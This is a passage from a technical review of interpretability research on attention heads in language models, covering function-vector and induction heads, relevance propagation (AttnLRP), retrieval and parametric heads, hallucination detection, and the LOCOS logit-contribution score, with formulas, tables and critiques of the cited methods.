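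The two groups of heads also overlap somewhat. In both Llama models, the head with the highest concept-copying score also had the highest function-vector score, by a large margin. Across all heads, the two scores had a weak positive correlation.

Function-vector heads carry the format of the examples as well as the task. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) presented seven tasks, such as finding antonyms, as open-ended examples in English, open-ended examples in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions. In Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models with up to 72 billion parameters, a task's function vector from open-ended prompts was nearly perpendicular to its vector from multiple-choice prompts. In one case, adding an antonym vector from multiple-choice prompts to Llama-3.1-70B raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 percentage points, because the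 answers in those prompts began with one.

Opiełka and colleagues then looked for heads whose outputs were similar for the same task, regardless of format. In each of the four models, at most four of the top 20 such heads were also among the top 20 function-vector heads, and in Llama-3.1-70B none were. Under the best conditions, a vector built from the format-independent heads changed the model's answers less than a function vector did, but it worked more consistently across formats. Patching finds heads that push the model toward the answer, so it can miss heads that represent the task more generally but have little effect on the patching score.

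### Heads that push against the answer

Averaging can hide heads whose effects oppose each other. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) studied three Pythia models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt gave four pairs of digits labelled A or B by an unstated rule, such as A if the digits add up to more than 7, and asked for the label of a fifth pair. Wang selected heads by how their direct contribution to the answer depended on the example labels, then patched their direct effects to find the direction in which each head changed the answer.

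Some heads supported the correct label and others suppressed it. Setting the suppressing heads' outputs to zero raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and type of rule. The largest gain, from 54.6% to 61.4%, was for the smallest model on one type of rule. Removing that model's supporting heads lowered the log-probability margin between the correct and incorrect labels by 0.25, while removing its suppressing heads raised it by 0.29. Removing both groups left the margin almost unchanged, so an experiment that only disabled them together could have made all of these heads seem unimportant.

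The gains in accuracy are less certain than the opposing effects, because replacing the suppressing heads' outputs with averages instead of zeros changed accuracy by anywhere from −0.2 to +7.4 points. The models were also weak at these tasks. Still, opposing effects can cancel out in scores that average over tasks. Wang found that a group of heads suppressed correct answers for one rule but supported them when the task was to give antonyms. The function-vector score of a head like that could be near zero when averaged over Yin and Steinhardt's 37 tasks.

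### How function-vector heads develop

Yin and Steinhardt also tracked the heads through the training of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many heads that became strong function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier, which then fell. No head that ended up as an induction head had previously been a strong function-vector head.

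They suggest two explanations. Induction heads may be an early stage that helps a model learn the more complex mechanism. Or the later heads may combine induction with other functions, so that their induction scores fall as their attention becomes more varied. The first doesn't explain the function-vector heads that never had high induction scores. The second fits poorly with the finding that disabling function-vector heads with low induction scores still has a large effect.

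Following the heads shows the order in which these abilities appear, but not whether one requires the other. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested this in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* by reducing the incentive to copy. They trained two models with a billion parameters each. In training one of them, they ignored errors on any token that an induction head could have predicted from an earlier pair of tokens. These tokens made up 31.7% of the text.

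After 5,000 steps, this model repeated random sequences with 13.3% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the normal model and 93.5% for a model whose training ignored the same number of tokens at random. Only one of its heads had an induction score above 80% at any point during training, while 12 of the normal model's heads passed that level early on before their scores fell.

The model could still learn tasks from examples. On 34 tasks that call for new answers, such as naming a country's capital, it averaged 19.5%, compared with 20.6% for the normal model. When the examples never contained the correct answer, it outperformed the normal model, 22.1% to 15.1%. It developed both function-vector heads and concept induction heads, and the function-vector heads still mattered for these tasks.

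Function-vector heads can therefore form without a sudden rise in strong induction heads, even if many go through an induction stage in normal training. Weaker induction could still play a role, because some remained. Both models also had low accuracies, and the main comparison used one training run of each.

### Training on extra copying

Sabry and Belz (2025) tried the opposite intervention in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*. They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, mixing short copying exercises into the training text. In one version, each exercise was a sequence of 20 random tokens followed by the same sequence again. Other versions repeated the sequence backwards or used both directions. The exercises became less frequent during training and eventually disappeared. Models of the same size trained for the same number of steps, so the exercises replaced some natural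 text instead of adding to it.

In models of the two smaller sizes, the exercises made induction heads appear in earlier layers and somewhat increased their number. But results on standard benchmarks barely changed at any size, and on 19 tasks learned from examples, the largest model did best when trained only on natural text.

Sabry and Belz then disabled the head with the highest induction score in each layer. They call these the top 2% of heads, but because they took at least one per layer, they disabled between 4% and 8% of the heads in these models. The table shows how much this changed accuracy on the 19 tasks, relative to each model's normal accuracy, and how much disabling the same number of random heads changed it.

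| Model size | Natural text, induction heads disabled | Natural text, random heads disabled | Forward copying added, induction heads disabled | Forward copying added, random heads disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

At every size, the model trained only on natural text lost more when its induction heads stopped working. So at the two smaller sizes, the models with earlier and more widespread induction activity depended less on their strongest induction heads. Sabry and Belz suggest that the exercises produced several heads that could replace one another. A high induction score therefore shows that a head has a certain attention pattern, but not that the model relies on that head.

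The results at a billion parameters don't show the same separation, because the model trained on natural text had both the stronger induction activity and the larger loss. The paper's abstract nonetheless describes the exercises as reliably increasing that activity. The smallest model's results are also unreliable, since disabling random heads improved its accuracy by 17%. Because Sabry and Belz didn't exclude function-vector heads from their ablations, some of the loss may come from heads that act as both induction and function-vector heads, as Yin and Steinhardt found in their first ablations.

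### From short prompts to long documents

All of these experiments used short texts. Feucht and colleagues' lists had ten items, Yin and Steinhardt's prompts had ten examples, and Sabry and Belz trained their models on at most 1,024 tokens at a time. The results show what heads can carry once they attend to the right place, but not how they locate that place in a long document.

In these prompts, a head can also easily find the right place by exact matching. In the "waxwing" test, the random tokens before the word are identical in both lines, and in the vocabulary lists, the item numbers match. Meaning matters only for what the head carries from there. In NoLiMa, by contrast, the model needs meaning to find the right passage but can then copy the answer exactly.

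A head that carries meanings might still help with that search, for example by bringing the meaning of "Semper Opera House" to a position where the model can connect it with Dresden. None of these experiments tested whether one does. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) also notes that induction heads need not be the same heads that retrieve a passage from far back in a text.

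## Tracing an answer back through the whole network

Patching measures a head's indirect effects, but it takes a separate run of the model for every head. Layer-wise relevance propagation estimates the effects of all the heads at once by working backwards from the answer. It divides the answer's logit among the components that produced it, then divides each component's portion among that component's inputs, and so on back to the input tokens. Each component's portion is called its relevance. A head that contributed nothing directly to the logit for "Yuki" can still have relevance if a later head used its output.

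Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025), in *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, used this method to separate heads that draw on a passage in the prompt from heads that draw on what the model learned in training.

### Dividing up the logit

Their version of the method comes from Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, and has a rule for each operation in a transformer:

1. In a sum or a linear layer, each input receives relevance in proportion to what it added. If input $i$ added $z_{ij}$ to output $z_j$, then $R_i = \sum_j (z_{ij}/z_j) R_j$.
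2. An activation function in a feed-forward layer has one input and one output, so the input receives everything.
3. Normalisation divides a vector by a measure of its size. The rule treats this divisor as a constant, so each number in the vector keeps its relevance.
4. When two numbers are multiplied, each receives half. Setting either to zero would wipe out the product, so neither has a better claim. Half of a head's relevance therefore goes to its attention weights and half to its value vectors.
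5. In the softmax, the raw score $x_i$ that produced attention weight $s_i$ receives $x_i (R_i - s_i \sum_j R_j)$, where $R_i$ is the relevance of the weight.

Suppose the logit for "Yuki" is 4, and a late head supplied 3 of this by reading from "House". The late head's relevance is 3, and half of it (1.5) goes to its attention weights and half to the value at "House". If an earlier head supplied two thirds of that value by moving the name there, the earlier head receives a relevance of 1. The earlier head contributes nothing directly to the logit because it wrote at "House", not at the position where the model produces the answer.

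The 1.5 assigned to the attention weights passes through the softmax to the late head's queries and keys. This way, a head that helped locate "House", perhaps by connecting the opera house with Dresden, can get credit.

If a head writes at the answer's position, the relevance the rules assign to it includes its direct contribution exactly. That contribution is $u_y \cdot h$, where $h$ is the head's output, and it is the relevance that flows back along the residual stream alone. The rest is the head's share of what later layers computed from that output.

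### The accuracy of the rules

If every rule passed on all the relevance it received, the total in each layer would equal the logit, but the softmax rule loses some. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that a softmax gives every position some weight even when all the raw scores are zero, so part of its output acts like a constant and absorbs some relevance. Adding the same number to every raw score also changes how the rule divides relevance among positions, even though the attention weights stay the same. *Revisiting LRP* (NeurIPS 2025) adds that existing methods ignore positional encoding, which also breaks the conservation of relevance.

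The rule for products has a different problem, which is that its scores depend on the order of multiplication. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If a network computes 2 × 3 first, the three numbers receive scores of 6, 6 and 12. If it computes 3 × 4 first, they receive 12, 6 and 6. Yet the two networks always give the same output, and setting any one of the numbers to zero lowers that output by 24.

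In another test, You and colleagues applied AttnLRP to BERT, a 12-layer model from 2018. They masked one token at a time and compared the change in the output with the token's relevance. On sentences from film reviews, the correlation was only 0.22. An older variant, which treats attention weights as constants and sends all of a head's relevance to the values, reached 0.52. On longer reviews the two were almost equal, at 0.25 and 0.26.

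Achtibat and colleagues had found the opposite ranking on Llama-2-7B. They removed many tokens in order of relevance and measured the gap between starting with the least relevant and starting with the most relevant. On Wikipedia text, this gap was 10.93 for AttnLRP and 7.85 for the older variant. So the better variant depends partly on the test and the model. The older variant has a clear drawback for finding retrieval heads, because it would not count a head's influence on where later heads attend. But neither test measured whether relevance ranks heads correctly, so the ablations below matter more.

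### Scoring heads with and without a passage

Kahardipraja and colleagues give the example of a passage that falsely says Mike Tyson was a firefighter in New York from 1980 to 1984. In the open-book condition, the model is given the passage and asked what Tyson has worked as. If it relies on the passage, it answers "firefighter". In the closed-book condition, it gets only the question, so it has to rely on memory and should answer "boxer". The questions come from NQ-Swap, a dataset that replaces the correct answer in a Wikipedia passage with a false one. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, all from 2024.

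For each answer $y$, the score of head $h$ adds up the positive relevance of its output over all token positions $i$ and dimensions $k$:

$$R^h(y) = \sum_i \sum_k \max\big(R(z^h_{i,k} \mid y),\, 0\big)$$

Here $z^h_i$ is the head's output at position $i$ before multiplication by $W_O$. The researchers then subtract the average closed-book score from the average open-book score:

$$D_h = \mathbb{E}_{\text{open}}\big[R^h(y_{\text{false}})\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{closed}}\big[R^h(y_{\text{true}})\big]$$

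The 100 heads with the highest $D_h$ are called in-context heads, and the 100 with the lowest are called parametric heads, after the parameters that store what the model learned in training. Because the researchers fixed the number at 100, the method can't show how many heads of each kind a model has.

They dropped negative relevance because this separated the two groups more clearly, but it also changes what the score means. The formula removes negative values in each dimension before summing across dimensions. A head with relevance of +5 in one dimension and −5 in another has a total relevance of zero but scores 5, more than a head whose only relevance is +3. A head that only suppresses the answer scores zero, the same as an idle head.

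The subtraction also compares scores for different answers, "firefighter" in the open-book condition and "boxer" in the closed-book condition. Relevance scores divide up the logit, so a larger logit means more relevance to distribute among the heads. If the logit for "firefighter" is twice as large, a head that does the same general job in both conditions might go from 10 to 20, a difference of 10. A head that only reads passages might go from 0 to 5 and rank lower. Open-book prompts are also longer, so positive relevance can build up over more positions. Scoring both answers in both conditions, and dividing each score by the total relevance, would help rule out these explanations for a large difference.

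### Disabling in-context and parametric heads

Ablations show that the heads matter despite these problems with the score. Kahardipraja and colleagues disabled in-context heads when the passage was present and parametric heads when it was absent, then measured recall, the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the response. In Llama-3.1-8B, disabling 20 heads reduced recall by 13.86% to 63.84%, depending on the condition and dataset. Disabling 100 heads reduced it by 44.26% to 68.66%, while disabling random heads barely affected it.

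The researchers scored and chose the heads using only NQ-Swap, but disabling those heads also reduced recall on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The chosen heads therefore do more than respond to NQ-Swap's altered passages.

Disabling 20 in-context heads reduced recall about as much as disabling 100 heads chosen by the copy-paste method. However, disabling in-context heads also noticeably lowered recall in the closed-book condition, where there was no passage to retrieve from. Some of the open-book damage must therefore come from something other than lost retrieval, such as failing to understand the question. Relevance finds heads that matter more for answering, but they may not all matter more for retrieval.

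Disabling parametric heads had a more specific effect. It did little harm when a passage was present, and slightly raised recall when the passage was false, presumably because the model's memory then interfered less.

### Task heads and retrieval heads

To find out which in-context heads read the question, Kahardipraja and colleagues looked at the relevance of individual attention weights. For each head, they added up the positive relevance of its attention to a set of positions $J$, from every later position $i$:

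$$\rho^h_J = \sum_{j \in J} \sum_i \max\big(R(\alpha^h_{i,j} \mid y),\, 0\big)$$

The heads with the highest totals are task heads when $J$ is the question and retrieval heads when $J$ is the answer inside the passage, such as the word "firefighter". Both kinds come mostly from the heads with the highest $D_h$, though some task heads have a negative $D_h$. Relevance for the question peaks in the middle layers and relevance for the answer peaks in later ones, which suggests that the model identifies what information is needed before it extracts the answer.

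The retrieval total, like the copy-paste score, misses a head that attends to "House" and pushes the output toward "Yuki", because it counts only attention to the answer's own tokens. Such a head could still be an in-context head.

Kahardipraja and colleagues then tested what each kind of head carries, using short biographies of 4,255 notable people. For task heads, they asked a question about one person, such as where he was born, and recorded the heads' outputs at the end of the prompt. They inserted these outputs after another person's biography, with no question in the prompt, and checked whether the model gave the second person's birthplace. Function-vector heads in few-shot learning carry a task in a similar way, but here the task came from a single question instead of an average over many examples.

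The researchers recorded the outputs of parametric heads on an unfinished sentence about one person and inserted them into a question about someone else. When they inserted outputs from "John Backus was born in" into a question about Helena Bonham Carter's occupation, Llama answered "computer scientist". The outputs therefore carried facts about Backus that weren't needed to complete the sentence.

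To test retrieval heads, the researchers hid the title of a famous poem in a biography and forced the heads to attend to it. The table shows recall in each experiment, with recall for random heads in brackets.

| Model | Task heads | Parametric heads | Retrieval heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.8 (18.0) | 38.8 (6.7) | 93.5 (15.9) |
| Mistral-7B | 88.5 (9.5) | 44.0 (13.0) | 97.0 (8.6) |
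| Gemma-2-9B | 88.0 (7.5) | 34.8 (6.8) | 87.4 (3.9) |

The retrieval result is useful because it tests the OV circuits. The researchers added 5 to each raw attention score on the title and then multiplied it by 1,000, which must have made the heads attend almost entirely to the title. Random heads given the same treatment rarely made the model repeat the title, so the selected heads write something that the others don't. But the experiment covers only literal copying, and it can't show that the heads would have attended to the title without the changed scores.

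The results for task heads also depended on strongly amplifying the heads' outputs, which the researchers doubled in Llama and Mistral and tripled in Gemma. Task heads that were also strong in-context heads weren't always enough. In Gemma, using only those heads reduced recall for birth dates from 99% to 22%.

### Tracing an answer to its source

If retrieval heads copy an answer from the passage, their activity should reveal whether the answer came from there. Kahardipraja and colleagues measured how strongly each retrieval head wrote toward a candidate answer's first token, using its normalised output and the token's unembedding direction. They trained a linear classifier on these measurements to distinguish answers in the passage from answers in the model's memory. To locate an answer, they weighted each head's attention by the same measurement $\ell_h$ and the classifier's weight $w_h$,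 then chose the position with the highest total:

$$\hat{\jmath} = \arg\max_j \sum_h w_h \, \ell_h \, \alpha^h_j$$

The classifier's AUC in the table is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen answer from the passage higher than a randomly chosen answer from memory. The other columns show how often each method located the right token.

| Model | Classifier AUC | Located by weighted attention | Located by AttnLRP |
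|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95% | 97% | 98% |
| Mistral-7B | 98% | 96% | 99% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 84% | 96% |

AttnLRP was more accurate, but it requires a backward pass for each answer, while the weighted attention uses only quantities from the model's normal run. Simply averaging the heads' attention gave results about 10% lower, so accounting for what the heads wrote helped.

The test is fairly easy because the false answer appears word for word in the passage and always contradicts what the model learned in training. In practice, a passage often agrees with what the model learned, and then it is much harder to tell which of the two produced the answer. The experiment doesn't cover that case, or answers that paraphrase the passage.

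### Detecting hallucinations from copying and stored knowledge

*ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang et al., 2024) also separates the passage from the model's memory, but attributes stored knowledge to feed-forward layers instead of attention heads. The goal was to detect hallucinations in which a model contradicts an accurate, relevant passage or adds claims the passage doesn't support.

Their external context score takes the 10% of passage tokens that a head attends to most, $I_h$, and averages the vectors $x^L_j$ at those positions after the last layer. It then measures the cosine similarity between this average and the last-layer vector at the current position $n$:

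$$E_h = \cos\Big(\frac{1}{|I_h|}\sum_{j \in I_h} x^L_j,\; x^L_n\Big)$$

The score is high when the text the head attends to resembles what the model is generating. Like the scores based on attention mass, it doesn't include the head's output.

Sun and colleagues identify copying heads with a separate score, calculated from the weights of the OV circuit. The score approximates the eigenvalue test that Elhage and colleagues used, partly by ranking heads by the absolute value of a matrix's trace (the sum of its eigenvalues). This is a strange choice because taking the absolute value discards the sign, so a head that strongly suppresses the tokens it attends to could rank as high as one that copies them.

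They convert the residual stream into next-token probabilities before and after each feed-forward layer and measure how much the probabilities change. They attribute this change to stored knowledge, although the layer could also change the prediction by processing information from the passage.

In Llama-2-7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 heads had higher external context scores for truthful responses than for hallucinated ones. The later feed-forward layers changed the predictions more during hallucinations. To test for causation, Sun and colleagues replaced the attention scores of 32 copying heads with random noise. Truthful responses were then less likely than when they did the same to neighbouring heads.

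ReDeEP predicts hallucinations by adding the scores of selected feed-forward layers and subtracting those of selected copying heads, with a fitted weight for each group. On RAGTruth, a set of responses with hallucinations labelled by hand, the better of ReDeEP's two versions had an AUC of 0.75 for both Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, compared with 0.73 and 0.71 for the best existing method. On a second dataset, Dolly, ReDeEP beat the best existing method by 8 points for Llama-2-7B and 12 for Llama-2-13B, but by only 3 for Llama-3-8B.

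Sun and colleagues also tested whether hallucinations occur because heads attend to the wrong text. They found the part of the passage that received the most attention while Llama-2-7B was hallucinating, and used GPT-4o to check whether it contained the information that the response contradicted. It did in 77.5% of cases. They conclude that the model usually finds the right information and then loses it. This is plausible, but without the same figure for randomly chosen parts of the passage, it's hard to tell how well the heads were finding the relevant text.

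The result also seems to conflict with Zhu and colleagues' finding that heads attended less to the relevant document when the model answered wrongly. But their prompts included 19 irrelevant documents, which made the right text much harder to find. Sun and colleagues suggest that when a model does find the right text, other heads may suppress what the copying heads have written. Neither their external context score nor a sum of positive relevance could identify those heads.

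## How logit-contribution scoring measures what a head writes

Gema and colleagues use Logit-Contribution Scoring (LOCOS) to distinguish heads that promote the answer from heads that suppress it. LOCOS multiplies a head's attention to each position by how strongly the head writes toward the answer from that position, and it keeps the sign of the result. Attention scores can't distinguish the two kinds of head, and a sum of positive relevance leaves out the heads that suppress the answer.

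This product is the direct contribution $u_y \cdot o_j$ from the first section. Researchers who study how models handle conflicting instructions also use it. *Who is In Charge?* (2025) sums it over all the heads in a layer to compare two sets of positions in a prompt, and *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) sums it over two stretches of the prompt. LOCOS uses it to rank heads by comparing each head's contribution from the needle with its contribution from everywhere else.

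### Calculating the score

Suppose the needle has $n$ tokens, and a head can attend to $N$ positions when the model produces the answer token $y$. The calculation has four steps:

1. For each position $j$, calculate the head's contribution to the logit of $y$:

$$\phi_j = \alpha_j \, (u_y \cdot W_O v_j)$$

2. Add up the contributions from the needle:

$$\Phi^+ = \sum_{j \in \text{needle}} \phi_j$$

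3. Add up the contributions from all other positions, and scale the sum down to the length of the needle:

$$\Phi^- = \frac{n}{N - n} \sum_{j \notin \text{needle}} \phi_j$$

4. Subtract, and average over all $T$ answer steps in the trials that the model got right:

$$\text{LOCOS}(h) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{\text{answer steps}} (\Phi^+ - \Phi^-)$$

The other positions include the haystack, the question and whatever the model has already written. An answer step is one at which the model generates a token of the correct answer, so if it writes "The character is Yuki", only the steps that generate "Yuki" count.

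Gema and colleagues calculated the scores on NoLiMa questions that need a single inference, such as connecting an opera house with its city. They used ten text lengths between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens, ten needle depths and three names for each question. A trial counts as correct if more than half of the answer's words appear in the response. A one-word name only has to appear somewhere in the response, so "Yuki or Mia" would pass.

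Because of this filter, the score describes how heads behave when retrieval succeeds. If a model fails on most long texts, its heads' scores come mainly from short ones.

Every answer step has equal weight, so a name with three tokens counts three times as much as a name with one. A name's later tokens may also be easier to retrieve. Once the model has written "Y", an ordinary induction head can find "Y" in the needle and copy "uki", even if the model first had to make an inference to find the right passage.

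### Two heads that read the same words

The paper illustrates the method with two heads that both read "Eiffel Tower" when the answer is "Yuki". Head A gives these words 0.30 of its attention but contributes almost nothing toward "Yuki". Head B gives them only 0.08 but contributes 1.3. If head B gave them all its attention, it would contribute 1.3 / 0.08 = 16.25. LOCOS ranks head B above head A, the reverse of a ranking based on attention.

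A head can write "Yuki" when it reads from "Eiffel Tower" only if earlier layers have moved the name there. Information in these models only moves forward through the text, so the needle must mention Yuki before the landmark. Modarressi and colleagues also wrote needles with the landmark first. In those, the vectors at the landmark can't contain the name, so a head has to read it from the name itself or from a later word.

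LOCOS doesn't show which of these happened, because $\Phi^+$ covers the whole needle, including the name. A head that copies "Yuki" can score as high as one that writes "Yuki" from the landmark. Adding up the contributions from the name's tokens separately would distinguish the two.

### A numerical example

The paper also includes a worked example for one head in Qwen3-8B, using illustrative numbers that don't come from an actual trial. A 12-token needle about Yuki and the Kiasma museum sits in a 3,000-token context. At the step that produces "Yuki", the head gives "Kiasma" 0.08 of its attention and contributes 1.3 to the logit for "Yuki" from that position.

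| Part of the text | Tokens | Total contribution | Average per token | Scaled to 12 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needle | 12 | 4.7 | 0.39 | 4.7 |
| Everything else | 2,988 | 58.3 | 0.02 | 0.23 |

The difference is about 4.5. Averaged over 247 answer steps in 200 correct trials, this head's score is 3.8 (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 4.5), and the score is positive in 94% of the trials. Gema and colleagues contrast this with a head whose score averages 0.2 (−0.1 to 0.5) and is positive in only 53% of trials. They wouldn't count that head as reliably active in retrieval.

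The head's total contribution to "Yuki" is 4.7 + 58.3 = 63.0, and more than 92% of it comes from outside the needle. It still gets a high score because an average needle token contributes 20 times as much as an average token elsewhere. LOCOS therefore measures how much the head's contribution is concentrated in the needle, and a head can have a large total effect on the answer without scoring well. Writing $\bar\phi$ for the average contribution per token makes this explicit:

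$$\Phi^+ - \Phi^- = n \, (\bar\phi_{\text{needle}} - \bar\phi_{\text{elsewhere}})$$

The formula takes a difference, so the score also depends on the size of the contributions. A head whose contributions were all a tenth as large would be just as concentrated but would score a tenth as much.

The example is also a strange choice for a head that retrieves strongly, because each unit of attention contributes more to "Yuki" when it falls on irrelevant text than when it falls on the needle. The paper doesn't mention this. Attention weights add up to 1, and "Kiasma" alone gets 0.08, so the text outside the needle gets at most 0.92. That text contributes 58.3, which is at least 58.3/0.92, or 63.4, per unit of attention. The needle contributes 4.7 from at least 0.08 of the attention, which is at most 58.8 per unit. If someone deleted the needle and the softmax redistributed its attention, the head's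 direct contribution would rise slightly, from 63.0 to at least 63.4.

Real heads may not behave like this, but the formula allows it because it compares the needle with an average passage of the same length. Most passages in a long text get almost no attention, so they contribute almost nothing. A stricter comparison would use the same amount of attention instead of the same length. If $M^+$ is the head's total attention to the needle, the change in the head's contribution caused by including the needle is

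$$\sum_{j \in \text{needle}} \phi_j - \frac{M^+}{1 - M^+} \sum_{j \notin \text{needle}} \phi_j$$

This is the signed version of Go and Park's method for choosing which tokens to keep in the cache, applied to a passage. In the example, its value is at most −0.37, while the LOCOS difference is 4.5.

### How little the rest of the text counts

In the example, LOCOS divides the contribution from outside the needle by 2,988/12, or 249. It would divide by about 82 at 1,000 tokens and by about 416 at 5,000. A head's score is therefore close to $\Phi^+$ unless its contribution from the rest of the text is far larger than its contribution from the needle.

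This makes the score less sensitive to distractors than Gema and colleagues suggest. They list as a limitation that related information elsewhere in the text raises $\Phi^-$ and lowers the score of heads that respond to meaning in general. But if the head contributed another 4.7 to "Yuki" from a decoy passage, its score would fall by only 4.7/249, or 0.02. A decoy could lower the score much more by drawing attention away from the needle, since that reduces $\Phi^+$. But if the head mistakenly attends to the decoy as well as the needle, its LOCOS score barely changes. QRscore has a similar weakness.

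Attention sinks also have little influence on $\Phi^-$, since their small contributions shrink further when LOCOS divides them.

### Comparing positions or decoding steps

Gema and colleagues call their comparison spatial because it compares different positions at the same step. A temporal comparison would instead compare the same positions at different steps. For example, one could take a head's attention to the needle while the model writes the answer and subtract its attention to the needle while the model writes other words.

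The temporal comparison misses heads that attend to the needle throughout. If a head gives the needle 0.20 of its attention at every step, the difference between steps is zero. Comparing the needle with the average of the other 249 positions instead gives 0.20 − 0.80/249, or about 0.197. If what the head writes from the needle also raises the logit for "Yuki", LOCOS counts that contribution toward the head's score.

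Comparing positions also removes contributions that are the same everywhere. If a head raises the logit of a common name by 0.01 from every position in a 3,000-token text, the 12 needle tokens contribute 0.12 and the rest contribute 29.88. The latter scales down to 0.12 for 12 tokens, so the score is zero. The contributions cancel only if attention is also evenly spread. A head that would raise the logit of "Yuki" equally from any position, given equal attention, still gets a positive score if it gives the needle a lot of attention.

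The spatial comparison requires only one answer token, which suits NoLiMa, where the answer is a name. It also avoids the copy-paste score's needle-length ceiling. But LOCOS measures heads only at answer steps, so it doesn't show whether a head writes toward "Yuki" only when the model is about to produce the name or throughout the response. Calculating the head's contribution to "Yuki" at the other steps would show this.

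The paper describes attention-based methods as temporal and cites Wu and colleagues as an example. That label doesn't fit the copy-paste score, HeadKV, or CompressKV, because none of them subtracts anything for other steps. The temporal comparison is still a useful contrast, but the argument against it doesn't apply to these three scores.

### Shared value vectors and computing cost

All the models Gema and colleagues tested use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same keys and values to save memory. In Qwen3-8B, each layer has 32 heads in 8 groups, so four heads share each value vector $v_j$. Each head's $\phi_j$ is calculated from the shared $v_j$ and that head's own attention weight and block of $W_O$. The four heads can therefore get different scores, and one can promote "Yuki" while another suppresses it using the same value vector.

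The calculation is cheap if one does it in the right order. Multiplying $W_O$ by every value vector would mean a large matrix multiplication at each position. The pseudocode in *Who is In Charge?* instead moves the answer's direction into the head's smaller space once:

$$u_y \cdot W_O v_j = (W_O^\top u_y) \cdot v_j$$

In a model with a 4,096-dimensional residual stream and 128-dimensional heads, the slow way takes about 1.6 billion multiplications per head for a 3,000-token text. The fast way takes about 0.9 million, because each position needs only a dot product of two 128-dimensional vectors. Gema and colleagues use the same shortcut.

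LOCOS therefore needs only one run of the model per trial, during which the researcher records its attention weights and value vectors as it generates an answer. Patching every head in Qwen3-8B separately would take another 1,152 runs per trial. The copy-paste score takes about as little compute as LOCOS and doesn't require access to the model's weights, as long as its attention is visible.

### Why the answer's direction may not be enough

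To justify projecting onto $u_y$, Gema and colleagues calculate how the model's loss, $-\log p_y$, changes with the vector $o_j$ that a head writes from one position. If that vector goes straight to the output, an approximation with its own problems, the gradient is

$$\nabla_{o_j} \mathcal{L} = -(1 - p_y)\, u_y + \sum_{v \neq y} p_v u_v$$

where $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. They treat the term with $u_y$ as dominant and conclude that a larger $\phi_j$ should lower the loss. But the probabilities of all the other tokens add up to $1 - p_y$, so together these tokens have exactly as much weight as the answer.

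A head that adds 3 to the logits of both "Yuki" and "Mia" contributes 3 by the LOCOS formula, but it doesn't help the model choose between the two names, since softmax probabilities depend only on differences between logits. It may still help the model choose a name over another kind of word. Wang avoided this problem in the experiments on Pythia models by projecting onto the difference between the directions of the correct and incorrect labels. This is easy with two possible labels, but for an open question, you would have to choose a competitor, such as the most probable wrong name.

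### Attention scores as special cases

Gema and colleagues show that LOCOS reduces to simpler scores under certain assumptions about what heads write. To see this, split what a head would write from position $j$ into a part along the answer's direction and a part perpendicular to it:

$$W_O v_j = c_j u_y + w_j^{\perp}, \qquad c_j = \frac{u_y \cdot W_O v_j}{\lVert u_y \rVert^2}$$

The perpendicular part adds nothing to the answer's logit, so

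$$\phi_j = \alpha_j \, c_j \, \lVert u_y \rVert^2$$

Here $\alpha_j$ shows where the head reads, and $c_j$ is how strongly it writes toward the answer from there. At a single step, $\lVert u_y \rVert^2$ is the same for every head, so it doesn't affect their ranking. It can affect the ranking when scores are averaged across trials, because different names have unembedding directions of different lengths, and names with longer directions count more in the average.

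Their first result, Proposition 1, assumes that a head writes toward the answer equally from every position, so that $c_j = c$. The score at one step is then

$$\Phi^+ - \Phi^- = \lVert u_y \rVert^2 \, c \left( M^+ - \frac{n}{N - n} M^- \right)$$

where $M^-$ is the head's attention to everything outside the needle. Since $M^- = 1 - M^+$, the bracket simplifies to $(N M^+ - n)/(N - n)$. It is positive when the needle gets more than its share of attention, which for 12 tokens out of 3,000 is 0.4%.

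This is a comparison of attention, but it doesn't yet give the same ranking as attention, because each head can have its own $c$. Heads A and B from the illustration could both satisfy the assumption, with a tiny $c$ for A and a large one for B, and LOCOS would still rank B higher. To get the same ranking, we must also assume that $c$ is positive, equal for all heads, and constant across steps.

Other assumptions lead to other attention scores. The table shows what LOCOS measures at one step if $c$ is the same for all heads. The middle row isn't in the paper but follows from the same algebra.

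| Where heads write toward the answer | What LOCOS measures, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| Equally from every position | Attention to the needle beyond its share of the text |
| Equally from every needle position and nowhere else | Attention mass on the needle |
| Only from the answer token, which occurs only in the needle | Attention to the answer token |

The assumption in the middle row is plausible when earlier layers have spread the name across the whole needle. Attention mass may therefore detect some of the non-literal heads that Gema and colleagues say attention scores miss. How much LOCOS improves on attention mass depends on how much $c_j$ varies among heads that attend to the needle.

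### Deriving the copy-paste score

Proposition 2 derives the copy-paste score from the last row of the table. It reuses the three assumptions from the section on that score: the head writes the direction of the token it reads, those directions are nearly perpendicular, and one position $j^*$ dominates the head's attention. It also requires the answer token to occur almost only in the needle, so that $\Phi^-$ is negligible. Under these assumptions, LOCOS gives a head about $\lVert u_y \rVert^2 \, \alpha_{j^*}$ at each step where the copy-paste score gives it 1, and about zero at every other step.

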